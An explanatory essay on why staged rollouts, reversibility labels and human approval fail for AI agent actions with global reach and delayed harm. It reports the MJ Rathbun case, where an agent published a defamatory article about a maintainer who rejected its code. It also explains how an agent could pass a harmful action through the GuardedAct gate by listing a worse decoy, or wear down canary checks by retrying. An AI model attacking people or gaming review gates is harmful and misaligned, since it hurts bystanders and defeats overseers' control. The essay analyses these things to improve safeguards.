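# AI agent actions with global reach and delayed consequences

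## Which actions are both global and slow

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as send messages, publish files, buy things or change code, while a chatbot only answers. Many methods for keeping agents safe come from software engineering. The operator tries a change on a small scale, watches what happens and reverses the change if it goes badly, and a person approves more serious steps beforehand. This works when an action affects few people and its faults appear quickly. But a public document, a new version of widely used software or a change to a pricing rule can reach a very large number of people within days, and the first sign of harm may come months later.

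In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library for converting dates and times hands the work to an agent in late April. The agent tidies the code, confirms that the tests pass, and publishes a new version to a public package registry, from which other programmers' systems fetch code automatically. Downloads begin within hours. By June, several larger libraries depend on the new version, and their users receive it without having chosen it. By August, companies have shipped it inside billing and payroll software, and nothing has gone wrong. On the last Sunday of October, clocks in Europe go back, one hour repeats, and every billing system that relies on the library runs that hour's charges a second time. The volunteer withdraws the version that afternoon and the registry stops offering it, but the copies inside other people's products keep running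 until somebody replaces each one.

Engineers use the term "latent defect" for a fault that is present from the start but causes no visible failure until some later condition triggers it.

### The terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent much as above, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs or spreads further. A fixed rule, a measurement, or a person can do the checking. In April the library passed one gate, its test suite, and would probably have passed a second if the volunteer had skimmed the changes and approved them.

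Blast radius is the number of people or systems an action can affect if it goes wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, defines it as the exposure an action can reach, counted in records, accounts, systems or dollars. The paper adds that the nominal figure is too low, because dormant permissions and unused tool access can become active during an attack. Exposure is the number of people or systems the action has reached by a given time, and blast radius is its upper limit. For the library, exposure grows from a handful of build systems on the first day to a large share of the billing industry by August.

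Reversibility depends on how fully the earlier state can be restored, who can restore it and how much effort it takes, so a yes-or-no label leaves out most of the information. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures that effort as a cost, using the example of a shopping agent for which returning goods costs ten units and every other step costs one. Undoing "add to cart" costs one unit. Undoing "place order" after the parcel has shipped costs at least twelve, since the agent must return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because the item may keep selling out before the agent can add it.

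Delay to evidence is the time between an action and the first observation that could show it was harmful. It can differ from the delay before the damage. In the library's case, both delays end in late October. If a user had read the code in May and reported the fault, the evidence would have come five months before the damage. The damage would have come before the evidence if the release had been leaking passwords since April.

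### Four combinations

Reach and delay vary independently, which gives four cases.

| Reach | Evidence | Example | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Fast | An agent overwrites a file in one project, and the tests fail within minutes | A sandbox, spending caps, a saved copy |
| Global | Fast | An agent changes a setting across a whole web service, and error rates jump | A canary (a trial on a small part of the system), then rollback |
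| Local | Slow | An agent shortens the time one firm keeps its backups, and the firm finds out when it needs an old one | Periodic audits, recovery drills, comparison with firms the change has not touched |
| Global | Slow | An agent releases the date library | None that works by trying, watching and reversing |

The safeguards for local actions limit what an agent can touch. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual safeguards as nested limits: a sandbox around the process, isolation of its files, restrictions on its network access, caps on how often it can call a service, and a budget. None of these helps much with the library. The volunteer gave the agent the job of publishing, so the network rules must allow it, and a single call that fits within the caps and budget is enough to reach everyone.

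A canary limits reach while the trial runs, but a trial on one user in a hundred would have shown nothing in May or July. An audit after half a year would find the fault. That may be soon enough for one firm's backups, because only that firm suffers and there is still a control group of comparable people or systems that the action has not touched. By October, few comparable systems remain untouched by the library.

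Whether a consequence counts as "slow" depends on how quickly the action spreads. A fault that takes three weeks to appear is slow if everyone installs the release within two days, but fast if the rollout takes a year. An action is troublesome when it reaches nearly all the people or systems it will ever reach before the first useful observation of its effects.

Nagaraj and Lee developed a formula for banks that helps show how wide reach and delay combine. They approximate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by one minus recoverability, and recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then remedying it. Suppose a remedy works nine times in ten when the harm is detected in time. For an overwritten file, with a 95 per cent chance of timely detection,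 recoverability is about 0.86 and about 14 per cent of the harm remains. For the library, with a 5 per cent chance, recoverability is 0.045 and about 95 per cent remains. Even with an equally good remedy, delay makes each failure more than six times as severe, and wide reach then multiplies the result.

### Global is not severe, and slow is not irreversible

How widely an action reaches doesn't determine how much harm it does. A misprint in a public document, for example, reaches everyone who reads it and hurts nobody. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents notice risk, separates reach from harm by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. In one variation, an agent has orders to shut down a computer at midnight, and the program running on it changes from a video editor to an intensive-care monitor. The shutdown may do great harm in the second version,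 but it reaches only one machine in both. Scale is a separate setting, which the paper illustrates with a message to one recipient and a message to all employees.

Delay and irreversibility also don't always occur together. The double charges in October took six months to appear, but the billing companies can refund them. If an agent posts a customer's medical file on a public page, nobody can undo the disclosure, even though the customer may notice it within the hour.

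Risk researchers were classifying risks by reach and delay long before there were AI agents. In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) sorted environmental and technological risks by eight criteria, including the extent of damage, its ubiquity (geographic spread), its reversibility and its "delay effect", the time between the triggering event and the damage. Two of their classes, named after figures in Greek myth, are relevant here. Pandora's box covers risks that are widespread, persistent and irreversible, with long-lived organic pollutants as the model case. Cassandra covers risks whose damage comes long after the trigger, such as climate change, and Klinke and Renn warned that this delay creates a false impression of safety. They gave priority to finding substitutes for Pandora risks, and proposed building public awareness and confidence for Cassandra risks, where the danger is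 that nobody acts.

The date library spreads like a Pandora risk and has the delay of a Cassandra risk, but it fits neither class well. Klinke and Renn assumed that experts already know a Cassandra risk is probable and large, and that the rest of society ignores those experts. In April nobody knew about the library, so raising awareness would have done little.

### How researchers classify agent actions today

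Recent schemes for classifying agent actions mostly grade them by how far their effects can be repaired. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was, and reversible actions have an exact inverse. With compensable actions, a payment or a counteracting step can make up for the harm but doesn't restore the earlier state. The paper's example is an email followed by a correction.

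Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer the most detailed version, with five classes and a suggested rule for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Someone recorded the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
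| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect | Never act alone |

They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Because of the last condition, an action meant to deliver content to outsiders always goes into R4. This holds even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it does not erase readers' memories or copies. Opinion differs on how to classify such actions. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable,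 while *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts notifying a customer and publishing in the same class, rated "hard to reverse".

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They placed 333 tools in R0 and 115, or 21.5 per cent, in R4. R4 holds more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. They call these figures counts of "draft judgments" and warn against reading them as measured rates of irreversible behaviour.

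The warning is fair. Sufi rated 148 of the 150 sampled tools, and 75 of those ratings matched the draft label. Sufi was hardly an independent judge, being a co-author who approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's proposals. Still, 67 of the 73 mismatches moved a tool to a higher class. Only one of the 31 tools with a draft label of "restorable" kept that label, while 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools kept theirs. This thin evidence suggests that people overestimate how easily they can undo things more often than they underestimate it.

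A count of tools is also a poor guide to what agents do. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of the calls irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. It judged each call separately and did not follow what happened afterwards. The agent that edited the date library would have contributed one call to publish and dozens of harmless-looking edits to such a sample, including the edit that contained the faulty line.

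The five classes leave out time to evidence. The library's release is R4, so under the suggested rule a person must authorise it, but in April that person has the same clean test results as the agent had. The label is the same whether the release's faults would show by evening or in October. Waghmare and Sufi provide an optional field for an "undo window", the period during which recovery remains possible. A thirty-day window is very useful if faults show within a week but useless if they take six months, so the field also needs a number for how long faults take to show. Other schemes have the same gap. Shang and colleagues vary six features of a risky action, including oversight and reversibility, but not delay. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) scores an action by reversibility, scope and privilege. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* is the furthest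 from accounting for delay. It recommends monitors that watch an agent as it works and halt it when something looks wrong, which helps only if signs of a fault appear while the agent is still working.

Delay also makes an action harder to reverse, though delay and reversibility are distinct. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved snapshot after someone else had edited the file erased that person's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the procedure stopped and left the file unchanged. The same problem is much larger when other people have spent six months building on a faulty library.

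### A premise to test

A gate may handle some kinds of global and slow actions well. For example, a test for the repeated hour, written in April, would have stopped the library's fault before it reached anyone. Such a gate doesn't depend on observing harm, so it works even when the harm is delayed, but somebody has to think of the right test beforehand.

Labels can also mislead. Waghmare and Sufi put a tool that writes to a database in R4, the worst class, because each write takes effect at once and the ordinary undo command then does nothing. When they saved the old values beforehand, they could restore them, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, their procedure left the newer value in place. So, with preparation, an action in the worst class could be contained. But they used a private test database that no outsider had read, so the result does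 not carry over to disclosure.

Nagaraj and Lee reach the opposite conclusion, with a proof that detection and repair cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes, as they state openly, that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action. In an earlier simulation in the same work, with illustrative numbers, review stops nine in ten of the harmful actions it examines, and the chance of an irreversible loss falls as review capacity grows. It therefore matters whether review can intercept a given action, and the answer may well differ between a public document, a persuasive message, a software release, a price and a change in the law. For each, it depends on how fast exposure grows, what a reviewer could have known beforehand, and how much anyone could still restore when the first evidence came in.

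## Why staged rollouts and approval steps fail on them

### How a canary works

A canary is a trial of a new version on a small part of a service. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, has the operator install the new version on a few machines and send them a small share of the traffic. The other machines keep the old version and serve as the control group. The operator then compares the two groups on a few measures that matter to users, such as the share of requests that fail and the reply time. If the canary does clearly worse, the operator restores the old version. If the two look alike, the operator gives the new version a larger share of the traffic and repeats the comparison.

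In the chapter's worked example, a faulty release fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives. If the operator installs it everywhere, 20 per cent of all requests fail until somebody repairs it. If the release gets only 5 per cent of the traffic, 1 per cent of all requests fail. The operator has to measure the old and new versions separately, because a 1 per cent failure rate across the whole service can look like ordinary noise.

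This calculation assumes that finding a fault and rolling back the release take about as long with a canary as without one, so all of the benefit comes from exposing a smaller share of traffic to the fault. A footnote limits the calculation to availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks, which restoring the old version cannot undo.

So a canary needs a separate control group, a signal that arrives during the trial, and a way to undo the change. Google's cautions show how easily each can be missing.

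A trial must last at least as long as one unit of work. For a system that encodes videos, that is the time it takes to encode a video. For the date library, it is arguably a whole year of billing, since the repeated hour comes once a year. But commercial practice favors shorter trials. Google points out that a team releasing daily cannot run one canary for a week, and that a team releasing twenty times a day needs a much shorter trial still. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's central system for evaluating canaries, which handles hundreds of thousands of changes a day and can evaluate a change with as little as five minutes of data.

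The canary and control groups also often share databases, networks and users, so a bad canary can degrade the control too. When both get worse together, the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore advises operators to check fixed standards as well, such as a maximum failure rate for the whole service. The problem is especially severe for actions aimed at the public. If an agent shows an article to 5 per cent of readers, they can forward it to the other 95 per cent.

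Without a control group, an operator can still compare the same system before and after the change. Google calls this risky because so much else changes with time. Even with a Monday release, the operator may be comparing a working day with a weekend. Over six months, the operator would also have to allow for new customers, the seasons and every other release in between.

### How much harm comes before the evidence

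Suppose an action has reached N(t) people after t days, and evidence of harm takes D days to appear. Nobody has a reason to stop the action before day D, and by then it has reached N(D) people. If it harms a fraction h of them once each, the harm before detection is h × N(D). If it keeps harming people every day, as a wrong price or a leaking program does, the harm is the daily rate of harm per person multiplied by the person-days up to day D, which is the area under the curve of N(t).

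Things that spread by being copied or depended on often grow by a steady percentage at first. Suppose an action reaches 1,000 people immediately and the number doubles every ten days, so after t days it has reached N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/10) people.

| Delay to evidence | People reached, starting from 1,000 | People reached, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,070 | 11 |
| 30 days | 8,000 | 80 |
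| 60 days | 64,000 | 640 |
| 120 days | 4.1 million | 41,000 |

Waiting 120 days for the evidence instead of one day multiplies the number of people reached by about 3,800. If the harm recurs daily, the total rises from roughly 1,000 person-days to 59 million, a factor of about 57,000.

The last column shows what happens if the agent starts with 1 per cent of the people and the action then spreads at the same rate. This cuts the harm by a factor of a hundred on any given date, but a trial that began with ten people still affects 41,000. The smaller start delays the harm by 66 days, the time the action takes to spread from ten people to a thousand.

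A proper canary does better than this because the operator holds the group at ten until the result is known. But that works only if the operator controls who receives the change, and the volunteer who published the date library did not.

If the group is held at ten, it is too small to show most harms. A statistical rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each of two groups at 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ², where p is the ordinary rate of some bad outcome and δ is the rise to detect. A trial of that size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent takes 7,600 people in each group. With ten people, the expected number of bad outcomes goes from 0.5 to 0.6, which nobody could notice. Rarer outcomes need far more people. Detecting the same relative increase from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent takes about 400,000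 people per group.

Google's example avoids this problem because its fault is large, raising the failure rate from almost zero to 20 per cent of requests. A slow harm may well be a modest rise in something that already happens, such as missed payments or wrong diagnoses.

The problems of delay and sample size also make each other worse. In the example above, exposure reaches 7,600 people on day 29. If the harm takes 120 days to appear in each person, the results for those people arrive around day 149, when the action has already reached 31 million. A larger sample would not reveal a latent defect like the date library's before late October.

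### What staging caught and missed in recent outages

Outages at three large technology companies in 2025 show where staged rollouts stop working. On 12 June, many of Google's cloud services began rejecting requests around the world. Google's incident report, reproduced on a customer's status page (Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025)), traces the fault to 29 May, when Google added a usage-limit check to the program that authorises incoming requests and rolled the code out region by region. The new code could not handle blank fields, but it would run only after a particular kind of policy change, so every region looked healthy during the rollout.

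Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database. The system copied it worldwide within seconds, and the authorising program crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within forty, but one of the largest regions took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover.

Google had rolled out the code in stages, but the code failed only in combination with the policy. If Google had also sent the policy to one region at a time, the first region would have crashed almost at once and the others would have kept running. Google now plans to spread such data gradually. The company also concluded that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code region by region, would have exposed the fault in staging. That seems right only if a policy with blank fields had arrived before the switch was on everywhere.

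Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It released software in stages but sent configuration changes to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. One such change disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and another cut off 28 per cent of the applications it serves for about 25 minutes on 5 December. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced a plan to stage configuration changes as well, and *Code Orange* (2026) reported in May that the work was complete. Internal configuration changes now go out progressively "in most cases", with automatic rollback. Both faulty changes broke traffic immediately, so such staging would very probably have contained them.

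Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February to a change that automated the removal of customers' address ranges. The company had made the change as part of its move to safer releases.

Microsoft's outage is the most instructive of the three because Microsoft did stage the change that caused it. Azure Front Door delivers customers' websites from more than 200 locations. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that on 29 October a faulty configuration went through every stage of the rollout and passed every health check. The crash came from a clean-up task that ran after the checks. By then the configuration was everywhere, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version used for automatic rollback. The rollout normally took five to ten minutes, so a fault that took slightly longer to appear could pass the health checks and end up in the rollback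 copy. Reloading the configurations from scratch took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft has since slowed these rollouts to about 45 minutes. It also moved the risky processing ahead of the health check, so a fault of this kind should appear within ten seconds. The second change matters more because it reveals faults sooner, and a slower rollout helps only if the fault appears before the rollout ends. The volunteer could have protected users of the date library by staging alone only by keeping most of them on the old version from April until the end of October, without any urgent repairs in the new one. Cloudflare's December change, for example, was part of an attempt to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole.

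### An automatic gate and a slow fault

Some researchers have built gates that score an agent's action before it runs. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose one called GuardedAct, for agents that repair failing web services. The agent suggests several repairs, such as restarting a component or limiting its traffic, and GuardedAct tries each one on a simulated copy of the service. It then computes a "rollback confidence":

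RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the action's blast radius, the sum of the services it degrades in the simulation, weighted by their traffic and by how long they stay degraded. Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the current incident. The reversibility score r runs from 0 to 1, where a restart scores 0.10 and a return to an earlier configuration scores 0.90. The action runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise it goes to a person.

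The gate did well on the job it was built for. In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, the service recovered 87.4 per cent of the time with the gate, compared with 64 per cent when the agent acted without any checks. The share of healthy services that the repair damaged fell from 25.6 to 5.2 per cent.

But the formula has no term for delay. The simulation follows each action for 60 simulated seconds by default, so a fault that appears after four months adds nothing to B. An action with no visible effect in that minute has B = 0 and gets a perfect score of 1, as the date library would have, provided that some other candidate has a blast radius above zero.

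Bmax also makes the score relative to the other candidate actions. Suppose an action has B = 10 and r = 0.1. If it is the most disruptive candidate, Bmax is also 10, RC is 0.10, and a person has to review it. If the agent also suggests an action with a blast radius of 1,000, the first action's RC rises to 0.99 and it runs automatically, although its effects are the same. These values are illustrative, as only the ratio matters. An agent could therefore, intentionally or not, get a harmful action through without review by listing a much worse one beside it.

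Because B can never exceed Bmax, RC can never fall below r. Any action with a reversibility score of 0.6 or more therefore passes regardless of its reach, including every return to an earlier configuration. An absolute limit on B would fix both this and the problem with Bmax, but it would not address delay.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach in *POLAR*. Their gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and scores that sequence by its weakest step. Any action with an external side effect scores zero, so the gate would have stopped the date library's release, but it would have stopped a flawless release too. Even in ordinary retail customer-service tasks, the gate lowered the average score of one of the stronger models tested from 0.38 to 0.17.

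### What a human approver can add

Actions that an automatic gate can neither approve nor reject usually go to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes an approval pattern in which rules block some actions and allow others, and a person decides the rest. It includes a warning that people who see too many requests begin to approve them by reflex.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures that reflex. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier,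 and the testers may have been more careless than owners would be because they were not working on their own projects. But the commands in the study were visibly dangerous. The text of a request to publish the date library would have looked fine, so even an attentive approver or a good classifier would have had no reason to refuse it.

People decide better when they have better evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43 per cent, and those who also saw the user's rule and a full log of earlier steps approved 33 per cent. A display that arranged the same facts to show their combined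 effect lowered this to 24 per cent, though this last improvement could be due to chance. But all of this evidence existed when the volunteers decided, whereas in April there was no log of what the date library would do in October.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows how many harmless actions an approver without such evidence must block. If a harmful action and a harmless one look identical to a gate, the gate must let both through at the same rate. Suppose a fraction p of all actions is harmful and the operator will accept harm from at most a fraction α of them. The gate then has to stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless actions. If 2 per cent of releases contain a hidden serious fault and the operator will accept 0.5 per cent, the gate must block at least three-quarters of the good releases. *G-CARB* proves this for software, but the argument depends only on the evidence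 available, so it also applies to a person who sees what the agent sees.

An approver can still help if they know something the agent doesn't. A programmer who once worked on payroll might well have asked about the repeated hour. An approver can also question whether the task is worth doing at all, and there is some evidence that people take this question more seriously than the approval of single steps. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its coding agent showed them, but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests.

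### Harmless steps that add up

Even a careful approver usually sees one step at a time, and long tasks contain many steps. Nagaraj and Lee give the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance that any single step is harmful. If h is one in a thousand, that chance is 9.5 per cent after 100 steps and 63 per cent after 1,000. By their formula, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 slightly less than doubles the risk, to 18.1 per cent, though they write that doubling the steps more than doubles it when h is small. Supervision also decreases as tasks get harder. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones.

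The formula assumes that a single step is harmful and that a good enough reviewer could pick it out, but sometimes no step is harmful by itself. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, which breaks no rule, and later asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient. A reviewer has to connect the two steps to see that the agent is about to send what the user prohibited.

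Measuring safety per step can hide how often runs cause harm. If every run of 200 steps contains one leak, the rate of harm is 0.5 per cent per step but 100 per cent per run. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this on AgentDojo, a test in which instructions are planted to divert an agent from its task. Their gate kept the rate of harm per step below the limit they set, but at three of the four limits they report, the share of runs with a harmful event was the same as with no gate, between 13 and 23 per cent.

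Canaries have the same weakness. Suppose an agent makes twenty releases, and each raises a service's failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point, starting from 5 per cent. By the rule of thumb above, the operator would need 760,000 people per group to detect one such rise. Each trial compares the new version with the previous one, which already contains all the earlier damage, so all twenty may pass while the failure rate climbs to 7 per cent. Google's system is vulnerable to this because, according to Davidovič and Beyer, it checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. It also learns from experience what counts as normal, so if a user keeps retrying a release that fails, the system eventually accepts the anomaly. An agent could retry far more often than a person would.

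The remedy for accumulation is to judge the whole history of actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and checks the combined effect before an action runs. For one agent, it cut the share of cases in which a forbidden effect occurred from 43.3 to 5 per cent. Yu and colleagues likewise set their gate according to the harm in a whole run, and average harm stayed within the limit.

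Both methods depend on harm appearing in the log while the agent is working. They suit a leak, because the log records the forbidden transfer. A fault that appears in October leaves no such event in April's log, so a gate tuned on past runs would count the date library's release as a success. Each log also covers only one agent's work. If fifty firms run fifty agents and each agent makes a small change to the same shared resource, nobody has a log that shows the combined effect.

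## Publishing information that cannot be recalled

An agent that publishes a web page can usually delete it with one command, but this removes only the agent's own copy. The effect of the deletion therefore depends on how many copies people and machines have already made. Six things commonly happen to a public page, roughly in this order.

| What happens to the page | What deletion still does | What it leaves |
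|---|---|---|
| Reading | Stops new readers at the original address | What earlier readers remember and have repeated |
| Copying | Breaks links that load the original | Screenshots, downloads and reposts |
| Indexing | Makes search engines drop the entry when they next visit | Entries for copies at other addresses |
| Archiving | Prevents further snapshots | Existing snapshots, unless the archive agrees to remove them |
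| Citation | Leaves a dead link, which may make a careful reader suspicious | The claim as other authors have restated it |
| Entry into training data | Keeps the page out of later collections | Copies in existing datasets, and whatever models learned from them |

People can read a published page within minutes, but citations and inclusion in training datasets can take months. If an agent deletes the page within the hour, some people will have read it, but hardly anyone will have cited it and most training datasets will have missed it. After six months, deletion does little to reverse any of these. How much of a publication anyone can undo therefore depends on how long it takes for evidence of a problem to appear.

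### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteers accept new code only if a human who understands the change vouches for it. On 10 February 2026, a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh turned down a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched the web for his coding history and personal details. It published an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The programmer Willison (2026), who wrote about the case under the same title, reports that the agent also linked to the article in the discussion of the rejected code. The agent later published an apology but left the article online.

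Matplotlib's gate kept the agent's code out, but the agent could post to its own blog without approval. The operator, who came forward anonymously, described the project as a "social experiment" and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and kept it running for six more days. The agent's personality file included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone.

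The operator's account may be false. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human had only posed as an agent. His evidence includes an activity log showing that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours in. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. Although this matters a great deal for assigning blame, it has very little effect on whether the text can be recalled, because the text spreads in the same way whoever ordered it.

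About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. He published his own account quickly and believes it has contained the damage for now. He says he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents work and had hours to spare that day.

A second false record followed on 13 February, when the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The reporter, Benj Edwards, said he had been working with a fever and had ended up with ChatGPT's paraphrase instead of the real words. 404 Media reports that the site removed the article the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later, when the editor published an apology. An archived copy survived. On the old page, Ars Technica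 explained only that the story "did not meet our standards", and Shambaugh found that some readers took this as doubt about the attack itself. He asked the site to restore the full text and state what had actually been wrong with it. Edwards lost his job, as Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

Both errors came to light within days because the person they concerned read what was published. Shambaugh's longer-term worry is that an employer's AI system will find the attack and treat it as true. That harm would come slowly, and he might never learn of it.

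### What readers keep after a correction

Someone who publishes a false claim can at least correct it. Psychologists have long used a story about a warehouse fire to test how well corrections work. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) used the story in four online experiments with 476 people. Participants read fifteen short messages. The sixth suggested that paint and gas cylinders carelessly stored in a closet had fed the fire, and some participants read in the thirteenth that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

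In all four experiments, people who had read the correction still blamed the paint and gas in some of their answers, although most of them remembered the correction. In two experiments, a correction alone did not significantly reduce such answers. The second pair of experiments added a group who read the claim only in its correction, and they relied on it about as often as people who had read both the original message and the correction. A public correction can therefore introduce a false claim to people who had missed it.

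On average, however, misinformation has only a small lasting effect on beliefs once it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of 0.05 between exposure to corrected misinformation and later beliefs, which is only just distinguishable from zero. They also found that corrections work less well after a delay or after people have heard the claim several times, and better when they come from whoever made the claim. An operator who corrects an agent's post at once should therefore do more good than a victim who rebuts it a month later.

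Laboratory results on withdrawing attacks on a person are fairly encouraging. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants 27 statements about a man called John. One was damaging, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later received a message withdrawing it. In two of three experiments the withdrawal removed the damage completely, and in the third some of it remained.

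Scientists can also be too pessimistic about corrections. A well-known analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to correct false beliefs about science mostly fail. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) traced this result to the analysis having pooled two different kinds of effect. They estimate that 35 per cent of the papers citing the analysis had by then used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

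But participants in these experiments see the correction, usually within minutes, and answer questions soon afterwards. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) tracked beliefs for longer, in two experiments with 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed people's minds at once, but the effect largely faded within two weeks. Reminders made it last longer. A single correction is therefore a weak remedy when the original page stays online.

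### Citations after a retraction

The best evidence on whether corrections reach the people who need them comes from science. When a journal retracts a paper, it publicly declares that readers should no longer rely on the paper, but normally leaves the text online, labelled as retracted. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found a median of 805.5 days between publication and retraction for papers on tumours of the brain and spinal cord.

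In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied 7,813 retracted biomedical papers. They collected 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the calendar year of its retraction, which gave most authors time to notice. Only 722 passages, or 5.4 per cent, mentioned the retraction, and authors used the papers in much the same way as before retraction. But three-quarters of the papers received six or fewer citations after the year of retraction, and citations to old retracted papers eventually stopped.

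Other counts look worse. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers 792 retracted papers, of which 238 had more citations after retraction than before. This is partly because a paper retracted two years after publication may have had five or ten years since then to collect citations.

Missing labels explain part of the problem. In a sample of 120 retracted computer science papers, *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found 115 still available, but only 98 clearly labeled as retracted on at least one public version. Direct appeals to authors don't achieve much. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) describes an attempt to notify 88 articles' authors that they had cited retracted work. Forty-four replied and eleven took corrective action.

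A claim can also spread without a citation to its source. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study in which researchers checked 161 articles that cited one retracted paper indirectly, through other papers. Twenty-three of them relied on the retracted paper's information without citing it, so a reader who looked up every reference would not find the retracted paper.

Notoriety helps a retraction take effect, but slowly. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a fraudulent paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38 per cent of citing works from 2005 to 2010 noted the partial retraction. By 2018, 54 of 61 citing works noted either the partial or the full retraction. Evidence from larger samples is mixed. *Are Widely Known Findings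 Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted papers and found that the most cited retracted papers lost the largest share of their later citations. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that heavily publicised papers gained citations after retraction. The first result is probably the better guide because that study had a control group, and a paper's citations can rise from year to year for many reasons.

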